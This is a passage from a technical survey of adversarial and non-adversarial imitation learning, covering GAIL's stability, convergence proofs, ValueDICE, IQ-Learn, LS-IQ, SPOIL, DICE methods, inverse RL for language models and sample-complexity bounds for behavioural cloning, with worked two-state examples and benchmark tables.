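Suppose the cost player raises $d$ at rate $x-\tfrac58$ and the learner lowers $x$ at rate $d$. Then $d^2+(x-\tfrac58)^2$ stays constant, so the two players circle the saddle point at a fixed distance. The average over a full circle is the saddle point, so the learner can use an average of its policies. Alternatively, a penalty on the size of $d$ acts like friction and makes the players spiral inward.

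Luo and colleagues treated GAIL's training as a system of differential equations. They found that if the entropy weight is positive, the point where the policy matches the expert exactly and $D=1/2$ is not an equilibrium. The cost is constant there, so only the entropy bonus acts on the policy, making it more random. This is the same bias that the entropy bonus caused with the squared-norm penalty, though they present it as a proof that GAIL can't converge to the expert. It can't explain instability at zero entropy weight, the setting Ho and Ermon mostly used.

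Luo and colleagues' remedy subtracts $\frac k2(D-\frac12)^2$ from the discriminator's objective, which pulls $D$ back towards 1/2. The full version also corrects the policy update, and they proved that it converges from nearby starting points when episodes last a single step. However, the policy correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner is trying to find. The practical algorithm leaves this correction out, so it has no convergence guarantee.

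The discriminator term still helped when Luo and colleagues added it to Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm and trained on four locomotion tasks and Reacher, with four demonstrations each. Training converged five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on HalfCheetah. The swings in return shrank by a factor of more than three on Walker and about ten on Ant.

### Convergence proofs

The first proof of global convergence covers linear-quadratic control, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2019) showed that alternating gradient steps reach a unique saddle point, and that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round. The proof requires that the starting policy keep the system stable and that the cost change slowly relative to the policy.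 A strongly convex penalty on the cost makes the saddle point unique, but it can also make the policy at that point differ from the expert's.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) extended global convergence to linear MDPs, whose transition probabilities are linear in a possibly infinite set of features. Its algorithm uses very wide neural networks for the policy and the reward, and reaches a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on what the networks can represent.

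For general dynamics, earlier work had guaranteed convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradients vanish but the policy may still be poor. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) proves global convergence for finite state and action sets, provided the objective is strongly concave in the reward parameters. The distance from the optimal objective value falls like $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ policy steps, or like $1/T$ for TRPO with an entropy bonus.

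The theorem's setting differs in two ways from GAIL as practiced. Its algorithm trains the reward almost to completion before each policy step, whereas GAIL takes a single gradient step. The theorem also needs a penalty strong enough to make the objective concave, because a neural-network reward isn't concave in its weights. This weakens the guarantee, which bounds the learner's worst shortfall against the expert only up to the penalty's largest possible value. Kamoutsi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether such methods converge at all with neural networks and nonlinear dynamics.

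Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, rely on averaging. They measure the learner's regret over $K$ episodes, which is its total excess cost over the expert under the least favourable cost:

$$\text{Reg}(K)=\max_{c}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\text{cost}_c(\pi_k)-\text{cost}_c(\pi_E)\big].$$

Both players use mirror descent, and neither solves an MDP. In each episode, the policy shifts probability towards actions with a low estimated total cost, and the cost rises where the learner visits more often than the expert. An exploration bonus lowers the estimated cost of rarely tried actions, so the learner discovers the dynamics as it goes.

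The regret grows like $\sqrt K$, plus a term proportional to $K$ that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. The average excess cost, which is the regret divided by $K$, therefore falls like $1/\sqrt K$ until it levels off at a value that depends on the number of demonstrations. The bound applies to the average over all the policies, so it can hold even if the latest policy keeps cycling without converging. The proof requires a tabular state space and episodes of fixed length. A neural-network version performed about as well as GAIL on continuous control tasks.

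### Half a million trained agents

Since the proofs establish little about neural networks, the choice between variants rests on experiments. In the largest study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained over 500,000 agents while varying more than 50 design choices. Their ten tasks covered five simulated walking and running robots and a five-fingered hand that turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. For the door and hammer tasks, they used demonstrations from both people and trained policies.

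They drew the settings at random and compared the 95th percentile of performance for each option. That percentile is roughly the performance a designer could expect after trying 13 random settings of everything else. The score averages returns over all of training, so faster learning raises it.

The absorbing state was crucial in tasks that can end early. Without it, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the alternatives in those tasks, where longer episodes go with better behaviour. Adding it removed this advantage, which supports Kostrikov and colleagues' explanation. With the absorbing state included, AIRL's reward did best on demonstrations from trained policies. FAIRL's reward did so badly in a first round that Orsini and colleagues dropped it.

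Rescaling the observations to a common range often had a larger effect than changing the reward or the reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. Orsini and colleagues found that starting with a cloned policy gave very little speed-up, although Ho and Ermon had expected a large one. The cloned policy usually deteriorated during the first updates because the discriminator and the value estimates were still random.

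The discriminator needed no explicit regularisation on the four easiest locomotion tasks, where most earlier papers had compared regularisers. On harder tasks regularisation helped, and spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply each layer can respond to its input, worked slightly better than the other methods. Dropout and weight decay, two standard tools of supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty designed for adversarial training. Without regularisation inside the network, the discriminator's best learning rate was at least a hundred times lower than the policy's.

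Human demonstrations changed several of these rankings. GAIL's reward beat AIRL's, regularisation became more important, and the discriminator worked better without actions as input. The human demonstrators could stop when they judged the task complete, whereas the learner always had to run for exactly 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's divergence works better in this case because its penalty for any single mismatch is bounded. The evidence is only suggestive, since just two tasks had human demonstrations, but it does cast doubt on benchmarks that use only trained policies as experts.

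The study also selected its best settings using the true reward, which someone imitating a real expert doesn't have. Sensitivity to settings is therefore a more serious drawback than the tuned scores suggest. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned GAIL and several related methods in a common set-up, and their main recommendation was to consider non-adversarial methods.

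### Learning the reward before the policy

NEAR, the 2025 method, removes the adversarial game by fixing the reward before the policy starts to learn. It needs only the expert's states, taken as successive pairs from motion-capture recordings. It adds random noise of various sizes to these pairs and trains a network by denoising score matching, learning the direction from each noisy sample back to the original. The resulting energy function, which serves as the reward, approximates the log-density of the blurred data. It is highest near the expert's transitions and falls off smoothly, so even a poor policy gets more reward as its transitions move closer to the expert's.

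The policy then maximises this energy by ordinary reinforcement learning. It starts with the largest noise level, moves to a smaller one when its return has risen enough, and moves back if the return drops. In the implementation, one network serves all the noise levels, and the reward is its output divided by the noise size, so the levels rank transitions identically and differ only in scale. This may be why switching between them made little difference to walking and running, though it helped with balancing in a crane pose.

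Fixing the reward has a theoretical drawback. Reverse KL is $\sum\rho\log\rho-\sum\rho\log\rho_E$, and rewarding the expert's log-density accounts only for the second sum. Without the first sum, nothing stops the learner from concentrating on the expert's most common transitions. In the two-state world, with no noise, the reward would be $\log\rho_E$. The policy that switches once and then stays in B earns −1.01 per step, while the expert earns −1.22, so the learner would not copy the expert.

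Diwan, Urain and colleagues compared NEAR with adversarial motion priors (AMP), a GAIL-style method for motion capture, on a simulated humanoid. The table gives the average error in body position after training, over five runs. Lower values are better.

| Motion | Recorded clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
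| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR came closer than AMP to the expert's smoothness on four of the six motions. Its position errors were clearly worse with only one clip. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of estimating a whole distribution from so little data, whereas AMP's classifier only has to tell two sets apart.

In the later trust-region study, which Diwan also led, NEAR had the lowest aggregate score, below GAIL's. Removing the changing discriminator made the reward stable but did not improve imitation on those tasks.

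## Removing the game by learning a value function

GAIL trains a discriminator to supply a cost, then uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm to turn that cost into values and a policy. Under the soft value equations, a Q-function determines both the policy, through the softmax formula, and the cost, by subtraction. A learner could therefore search over Q-functions without a discriminator or a separate reinforcement-learning step.

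### Writing the cost as a difference of values

Maximum-entropy planning computes $Q=c+\gamma PV$ from a known cost. Reading the equation backwards gives the cost that goes with any chosen $Q$ and policy $\pi$:

$$c(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s'),\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big[Q(s,a)+\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

Papers that use rewards instead of costs write $r$ for $c$ and flip the sign of the logarithm. Garg and colleagues call this map the inverse soft Bellman operator. They proved that, for a fixed policy, every cost comes from exactly one $Q$, so the change of variables loses nothing.

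The benefit appears in the learner's expected cost minus its entropy. Along a run, each step contributes the value of the current state minus $\gamma$ times the value of the next one. The next step adds that second value back, with the same discount, and so on down the run. Everything cancels except the value at the start:

$$\rho_\pi\cdot c-H(\rho_\pi)=(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)\,V^\pi(s).$$

The left side depends on where the policy goes over a whole run, while the right side needs only start states. In the two-state world, suppose the uniform policy has the cost $\log(\rho/\rho_E)$, which is 0.88, −0.22, −0.81 and 0.29 in the usual order, with no entropy term. The average cost over the policy's occupancies is 0.179. Its total expected cost from A is 0.358, and half of that is also 0.179. An ordinary algorithm would have to run the policy to find the 0.358, but when $Q$ is itself the unknown,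 the learner takes this number from its current guess of $Q$.

### ValueDICE

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, applied the idea to the reverse KL divergence. They started from a classical formula for it,

$$\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_E)=\max_c\Big\{\rho\cdot c-\log\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,e^{c(s,a)}\Big\},$$

where the best cost is $\log(\rho/\rho_E)$ up to a constant. The term $\rho\cdot c$ would normally require fresh samples from the learner. They substituted $c=\nu-\gamma P^\pi\nu$, where $\nu$ is a Q-function without entropy and $P^\pi\nu$ averages it over the next state and the learner's next action. The sum telescopes and leaves

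$$\min_\pi\max_\nu\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0,\pi}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[e^{\nu-\gamma P^\pi\nu}\big]\Big\}.$$

This is ValueDICE (DICE stands for distribution correction estimation). It needs start states and the expert's recorded transitions. Discriminator-Actor-Critic also reused old data, but it compared the expert with a mixture of past policies, whereas ValueDICE's objective is still the divergence between the expert and the current policy. ValueDICE has no explicit reward and no separate reinforcement-learning step, but it is still a game because $\nu$ maximizes the objective while $\pi$ minimizes it.

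The logarithm is applied to an average, so a gradient computed from a small batch is biased. Kostrikov and colleagues noted this but found that reducing the bias made a negligible difference on their benchmarks. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, considered the bias more serious. They also objected that the change of variables relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training, and that when demonstrations are scarce, ValueDICE mixes in the learner's own stored transitions, which changes the problem.

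Scarce demonstrations cause trouble when the policy gives some probability to an action that no demonstration contains. No term in the formula penalises a large $\nu$ at that state-action pair, so the maximising player can raise it without limit, which also raises the start states' values. The maximum is then infinite, because the reverse KL is infinite when the learner visits pairs outside the expert's support.

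*Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with four sets of demonstrations from policies trained by different algorithms. The results depended on the set, and ValueDICE sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy. Garg and colleagues trained ValueDICE on the same task with one demonstration and saw it start to overfit after about 100,000 updates.

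### IQ-Learn: one function to maximise

Garg and colleagues made the same substitution in Ho and Ermon's saddle-point function, entropy included. It becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)V^\pi(s)-\rho_E\cdot c-\psi(c),\qquad c=Q-\gamma PV^\pi.$$

For a fixed $Q$, the policy enters only through $V^\pi$. The softmax policy makes $V^\pi$ as small as possible in every state at once, with minimum $V(s)=-\log\sum_a e^{-Q(s,a)}$. A smaller $V^\pi$ lowers the first term. It also raises the cost of the expert's pairs, which lowers the rest, as long as $\rho_E\cdot c+\psi(c)$ increases with the cost. So the softmax policy is the best reply to $Q$, and the inner minimisation disappears. With the chi-squared penalty, IQ-Learn maximises

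$$J(Q)=(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)V(s)-\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\Big[c_Q+\tfrac14c_Q^2\Big](s,a),\qquad c_Q=Q-\gamma PV.$$

The maximum is the saddle point of the original game. The proof that $J$ is concave assumes that the bracket increases with the cost, which is true only for costs above −2. The optimal cost, $2(\rho/\rho_E-1)$, never falls below −2, but a half-trained network can produce costs that do, and $J$ is not guaranteed to be concave there. Garg and colleagues argue that moving the policy towards the softmax is still the right direction there, while an adversarial gradient step like ValueDICE's can lead away from the solution.

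The formula simplifies further. The expert's own occupancies satisfy the flow equations, so the start-state term can be rewritten as an average over the expert's pairs:

$$J(Q)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\log\pi_Q(a|s)-\frac14\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,c_Q(s,a)^2.$$

The first sum is the log-likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises. Without the penalty on large costs, IQ-Learn is the same as behavioural cloning, and the problem no longer depends on the transition probabilities. With perfect data, this penalty is the only source of difference between the two methods.

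For the running example's expert, the maximum can be found by hand. The soft values are −1.14 in A and −1.41 in B.

| State and action | $Q$ | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| A, switch | −0.77 | 0.69 | −0.07 |
| B, stay | −1.03 | 0.68 | −0.33 |
| B, switch | −0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $e^{V(s)-Q(s,a)}$. The cost of each action is $Q(s,a)$ minus half the value of the next state, so the cost of staying in A is $0.03+0.57=0.60$. The learner leaves A with probability 0.69, compared with the expert's 0.75, because of the usual bias from the entropy bonus.

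When there are few actions, a network can output one $Q$ value per action, and Garg and colleagues implemented the method by adding about 15 lines of code to standard soft Q-learning. With continuous actions, the log-sum-exp becomes an intractable integral. A second network must then approximate the softmax policy, so the method goes back to training two networks in turn.

Training directly on start states also worked poorly because the network overfitted their values. $\mathbb{E}[V(s)-\gamma V(s')]$ is the same under every policy's occupancy, so the implementation averages this quantity over transitions, half from the learner's stored experience and half from the demonstrations. Offline, it uses only the demonstrations.

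### The 2021 results

With a single demonstration per task, the simulated robots earned these average returns:

| Task | GAIL | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
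| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

The Humanoid row stands out because Ho and Ermon had used at least 80 demonstrations on that task. On Atari games, IQ-Learn learned from images and 20 demonstrations. It scored 19 on Pong against the expert's 21, and 320 on Breakout against 376, but fell well short on BeamRider, with 3,025 against 4,295. IQ-Learn converged in about 300,000 steps, while GAIL and ValueDICE were still near random after a million.

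A small constructed example shows the benefit of using the dynamics. An action in the first state leads half the time to a good state and half the time to a side state, from which one particular action leads back. The only demonstration never visits the side state, so behavioral cloning has no data on how to act there. It scored 54 out of 100, while IQ-Learn, with access to the environment, scored 100. On CartPole, with one demonstration and no access to the environment, removing the link between successive states by setting $\gamma$ to zero made training unstable and the return decayed, so that link seems to help offline too.

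Garg and colleagues also compared the recovered rewards with the true ones and found correlations of 0.99 on CartPole and Hopper, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on Pong. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, a simpler method that gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every learner step 0. The Hopper comparison used total rewards over whole episodes, which is a lenient test because errors at individual steps can cancel.

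### What LS-IQ found in the regulariser

IQ-Learn's theory penalises squared costs on the expert's pairs. In continuous control this was unstable, and the implementation penalised them on the learner's pairs as well. Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what that change does. Let $\kappa$ be the weight of the penalty, split equally between the two sets of pairs. Completing the square turns the cost player's problem into a regression, which minimises

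$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\Big(c(s,a)+\frac1\kappa\Big)^2+\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\Big(c(s,a)-\frac1\kappa\Big)^2.$$

The implied cost should be $-1/\kappa$ on the expert's pairs and $+1/\kappa$ on the learner's, and where the two overlap the best compromise is

$$c=\frac1\kappa\cdot\frac{\rho-\rho_E}{\rho+\rho_E}.$$

For the uniform policy with $\kappa=1$, the costs are 0.41, −0.11, −0.38 and 0.14, compared with 2.80, −0.40, −1.11 and 0.67 under the original penalty. If the expert never stayed in A, the original cost there would be infinite, while the new one would be exactly 1. An unbounded target can make a Q-network diverge. Substituting $c=Q-\gamma PV$ turns the regression into an ordinary Bellman-error problem with two fixed rewards, which is close to SQIL.

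But the new penalty depends on the learner's occupancies, so the softmax of $Q$ is no longer the best reply to it. LS-IQ, the method that Al-Hafez and colleagues built on this analysis, can restore the correct reply by training an extra function that adds up the learner's future squared costs. It also makes three changes that stabilise training:

- IQ-Learn treats the value after an episode ends as zero, which is the reward bias that Discriminator-Actor-Critic had corrected in GAIL. LS-IQ gives the absorbing state its proper discounted total. On a toy task in which a point had to reach a target without touching a forbidden zone, IQ-Learn didn't reach the target consistently and the corrected version did.
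- Since costs are bounded, so are total costs. LS-IQ clips the values it trains towards to that range.
- On expert pairs, it trains $Q$ towards the best possible total, $-1/(\kappa(1-\gamma))$, instead of a target that contains the network's own estimate of the next state.

The ablation results fit the theory somewhat poorly. The extra function that the derivation requires had little effect, while fixing the expert's targets improved performance significantly, even though this biases the objective and the paper justifies it only by intuition. With that change, LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn on six locomotion tasks.

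LS-IQ also worked when the demonstrations contained only states. In that case, IQ-Learn substitutes the current policy's actions for the expert's, which did poorly on these benchmarks. LS-IQ instead trains a model on the learner's experience to predict which action connects two successive states, and uses the predictions as the expert's actions. Its returns were similar to those with the expert's real actions. However, LS-IQ scored below GAIL in a more recent trust-region study by Diwan and colleagues (2026).

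### Errors that cancel

Estimating the squared cost from data introduces another approximation. The derivation squares $Q-\gamma PV$, where $PV$ is an average over next states, but a recorded step has only one next state. Replacing the average with $V(s')$ at that state adds $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $V(s')$ in expectation, which penalizes values that vary across an action's possible next states. The standard benchmarks would hardly show this effect because their simulated robots move deterministically.

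Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove the extra variance by training a second function to predict the next value. They mainly object to inferring a reward from a matched policy at all. They prove that the gap between the expert's expected reward and the learner's equals the learner's Bellman error averaged over the expert's pairs, where the Bellman error is the amount by which the learner's Q-function violates the Bellman equation for the true reward. A perfect match makes this average zero, but the error at individual pairs can still be nonzero.

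In the two-state world, for example, adding the flat cost 0, 1, −1 and −2 to any cost changes no policy's expected cost. A Q-function that fits the original cost perfectly has Bellman errors of 0, 1, −1 and −2 under the new one, and comparing occupancies cannot show which of the two costs is true.

Kang and colleagues conclude that subtraction is not a valid way to obtain the reward from such a $Q$. They are right if the goal is the expert's true reward. But by construction, subtraction still gives a cost for which the learned policy is soft-optimal, which may be enough for a user who only wants to explain the policy in the original environment.

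Even this more modest use requires the dynamics, because computing $c(s,a)$ requires knowing or observing what follows $a$ in $s$. The Q-value of an untried action therefore can't yet be converted to a cost. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so the rewards can't simply be carried over to a new environment.

Kang and colleagues remedy this by assuming that the reward of one action, the anchor, is known in every state. They maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions and penalise the Bellman error at the anchors. Suppose we know that staying costs $2\log3$ in A and nothing in B. The expert stays in A with probability 1/4, so $V(A)=2\log3+\tfrac12V(A)+\log\tfrac14$, which gives $V(A)=1.62$. In the same way, $V(B)=-0.58$. Subtraction then gives a cost of $2\log3$ for switching out of A and zero for switching out of B. The two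 known costs therefore determine the other two, and the method depends entirely on the known ones being right.

### A guarantee, and the game again

IQ-Learn's proofs concern an exact optimum with unlimited data. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, bound the error with finite data and no access to the environment. They start from a standard identity, which in terms of costs is

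$$\text{cost}(\pi)-\text{cost}(\pi_E)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\big[V^\pi(s)-Q^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where costs are averages per step and the values contain no entropy. The learner's excess cost is the amount by which its own actions look worse than the expert's, in the states the expert visits, when the learner's true Q-function is the judge. Nobody knows $Q^\pi$. If it lies in a known class, the worst $Q$ in that class gives an upper bound, and the learner can work on making the bound small.

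Their algorithm, SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), begins with the uniform policy and repeats two updates:

1. Find the $Q_k$ in the class that makes the current policy look worst against the expert's recorded actions.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{-\eta Q_k(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescale.

After $K$ rounds it returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. The assumption is about the environment: the Q-function of *every* policy must be a linear combination of $d$ known features. The expert can be anything, including a person whose behaviour changes over time. With $A$ actions, an expected excess cost of at most $5\varepsilon$ per step takes

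$$K=\frac{2\log A}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{rounds and about}\ \frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\ \text{expert state-action pairs},$$

up to constants and logarithms in the second figure. For ten actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, this is 1.15 million rounds. The rounds are cheap, because in the linear case step 1 has a closed form. If the Q-functions belong to a general class instead, the data requirement grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples instead of four. Step 1 may then have no efficient solution.

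Neither the loss nor the data contains a next state, so the dynamics enter only through the assumption that the features can represent every Q-function. A full table, with $d$ equal to the number of state-action pairs, always satisfies this assumption. But the worst $Q$ then penalises every difference between the learner's action probabilities and the expert's, so the method is back to behavioural cloning. The guarantee is useful when a few features capture the environment, which a designer can't easily check without knowing the environment.

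Without entropy or a cost penalty, SPOIL and IQ-Learn have the same objective. IQ-Learn solves for the policy first and then searches over $Q$, but Moulin and colleagues point out that the function it maximises can be very jagged without regularisation. SPOIL, which has the finite-data guarantee, solves for $Q$ first and improves the policy in small steps, so it restores the two-player game that IQ-Learn had reduced to one player.

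One experiment used a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. One expert was a softmax policy with seven parameters, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to imitate it. SPOIL did well with both, while cloning did much worse when it had to fit the neural-network expert. The environment was far simpler than the policy class, which favours SPOIL, and the paper says the opposite isn't unusual. On CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, a neural-network version of SPOIL did about as well as IQ-Learn and better than cloning. That version takes one gradient step instead of finding the exact worst $Q$ that the proof requires. The comparison also uses the best policy each method found during training, which someone without the true reward couldn't identify.

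### Adding unlabelled data

A robotics team may have a few good demonstrations and a large archive of unrelated behaviour. Later DICE methods use the archive to learn the dynamics. In the hardest version, the demonstrations contain only states, as a video would.

SMODICE (2022), as Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, describe it, first trains a classifier to tell the expert's states from the archive's. This gives a cost $c(s)=\log(\rho_I(s)/\rho_E(s))$, where $\rho_I$ describes the archive. It then looks for occupancies with a low cost that stay close to the archive:

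$$\min_\rho\ \rho\cdot c+\text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_I)\quad\text{subject to the flow constraints.}$$

This objective is an upper bound on the reverse KL between the learner's and the expert's *state* frequencies. With a multiplier $V(s)$ on each flow equation, the solution is

$$\rho(s,a)\propto\rho_I(s,a)\,e^{-[c+\gamma PV-V](s,a)}.$$

The exponent is the reduced cost from the linear program. Training $V$ is a single convex problem when states fit in a table. The policy is then trained to clone the archive's actions, each weighted by the exponential, so an archived step gets a larger weight if it led to states the expert visits.

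The two-state world shows how much the archive matters. Suppose the archive came from the uniform policy. Its share of time in A is 75%, while the expert's is 62.5%. The solution is a policy that moves to B with probability 0.56 from either state and spends 72% of its time in A. The learner gets only part of the way to the expert's share because the KL term penalizes it for choosing actions in different proportions from the archive.

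SMODICE also requires the archive to cover every state the expert visits. Yan and colleagues' PW-DICE drops this requirement by matching states with a Wasserstein distance. They found that the choice of ground distance matters: in an older method that rewards archived trajectories for lying close to the expert's, switching between cosine and Euclidean distance changed the results substantially. PW-DICE therefore learns a distance from the archive, in which two states are close if trajectories connect them. Its objective includes SMODICE's as a special case, and the paper reports improvements over several earlier methods. LobsDICE, a close relative of SMODICE, matches pairs of successive states, which carry some information about the missing actions.

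### Language models

Training a language model to predict the next token is offline imitation. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the human writer is the expert. Moulin and colleagues use this case to motivate their approach. The usual theory of cloning assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a known class. This is implausible for human writers, but models trained this way still perform well. They suggest that theory may do better to start from the structure of the environment, since text forms a tree in which every token leads to exactly one new state.

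That structure also removes two of the objections to IQ-Learn. Because the next state is certain, the squared cost has no extra variance, and a token's cost can be computed without a model of the dynamics. The objective becomes the usual log-likelihood minus a penalty on $(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'))^2$. Adding the same number to every token's score after a given piece of text doesn't change the probabilities, so likelihood training alone doesn't determine that number. The penalty determines it by tying the scores at one position to those at the next.

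Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast inverse soft Q-learning in this way, as maximum likelihood with a temporal-difference regulariser, and used it to fine-tune large language models. They reported that it kept the generated text more diverse than plain maximum likelihood did while maximising task performance, even on a fixed dataset with no new text from the model. The Bellman-error objection still applies to the token rewards they extracted, because reward can move from one token to a later one, with an adjustment for discounting, without changing the total for any complete text.

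## How much data a matching guarantee needs

A learner that matches the expert's occupancies exactly has the same expected cost as the expert under any cost function. In practice the match is approximate, because the learner sees a limited number of demonstrations.

The L1 distance between the two occupancy measures is the largest difference in average cost per step under any cost between −1 and 1. Dividing it by $1-\gamma$ bounds the difference in total discounted cost:

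$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big|\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)c(s,a)\Big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big|\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big|.$$

In the two-state world, the uniform policy is at L1 distance 16/32 from the expert and $\gamma=0.5$, so its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most 1. Most cost functions give a much smaller excess. For example, a cost of 1 in A and 0 in B gives an excess of 0.25.

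*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) compares this bound with the usual one for behavioural cloning. Let $\epsilon_{BC}$ be the L1 distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visits. For a single agent, the gap in total cost is then at most $\epsilon_{BC}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The uniform policy has $\epsilon_{BC}=0.5$, so the cloning bound is 2, twice the occupancy bound. With $\gamma=0.99$, an occupancy error of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 1, while an action error of 0.01 allows a gap of up to 100. However, the two errors are different quantities, and the same demonstrations may make one much smaller than the other, so a fair comparison has to count the demonstrations each method needs.

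### Three sources of error

The learner doesn't know $\rho_E$. It has $N$ expert runs, and the visit frequencies in those runs give an estimate $\hat\rho$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|\rho-\rho_E\|_1\le\|\rho-\hat\rho\|_1+\|\hat\rho-\rho_E\|_1.$$

The learner chooses $\rho$ to make the first term, $\|\rho-\hat\rho\|_1$, small. It could choose the expert's policy, so the best achievable value is at most $\|\rho_E-\hat\rho\|_1$, the estimation error. If the learner stops within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the best value, its distance from the expert is at most $2\|\rho_E-\hat\rho\|_1+\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces this style of argument to the 2004 and 2007 apprenticeship-learning papers.

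The single demonstration used earlier has frequencies $(0,9,5,2)/16$ and an estimation error of 10/32, so the bound on the total cost gap is $2\times0.3125/0.5=1.25$. Moves in this world always succeed, so some policy reproduces the frequencies exactly. The first term is then zero and the bound falls to 0.625. When moves are random, frequencies from a few runs usually violate the flow constraints, so no policy can match them exactly.

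More demonstrations reduce the estimation error. For a deterministic expert, Xu and colleagues put it at roughly $\sqrt{|S|/N}$ at each time step, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. With 20 states, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 2,000 demonstrations. The optimisation error $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ instead shrinks with more computation, at rates like those of the primal-dual methods.

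Unknown dynamics cause a third error. The learner has to compare its own policy's occupancies with $\hat\rho$. If the transition probabilities are unknown, it must estimate those occupancies by running the policy or learning a model, and either method needs enough experience of the environment to be accurate.

### The old case against cloning

Most of the theory of cloning concerns episodes of a fixed length $H$ (no longer the entropy), called the horizon, which corresponds to $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the discounted setting. Let $R$ be the largest total reward an episode can give, and suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner picks its policy from a finite class $\Pi$.

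The traditional argument has two steps. Supervised learning from $N$ runs gives a policy that disagrees with the expert on a fraction of steps of order $\log|\Pi|/N$, measured in the states the expert visits. Because errors compound, each disagreement may then spoil the rest of the episode. There are $H$ chances for this to happen, so the loss is of order

$$RH\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R=H$ and the loss grows with the square of the horizon. This motivated methods such as DAgger (2011), in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states the learner reaches. DAgger's bound has $\mu$ in place of $R$, where $\mu$ is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, $\mu$ is a small constant and the loss grows only linearly.

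### Counting runs instead of steps

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the traditional argument is too pessimistic for a common form of cloning. Each of its two steps can be tight, but in different situations. Suppose the learner gets every action wrong on one run in a thousand and makes no mistakes on the others. The fraction of wrong steps is 1/1000, and the old bound gives a loss of $RH/1000$. But a run can't lose more than $R$, so the true loss is at most $R/1000$. If a single early mistake ruins that run instead, the loss is again at most $R/1000$, but the fraction of wrong steps in the expert's states is $H$ times smaller.

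Foster and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as one observation. They consider cloning with log loss, which picks the policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. This is maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over runs. By standard results, the squared Hellinger distance between the estimated and true distributions is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities under the two distributions.

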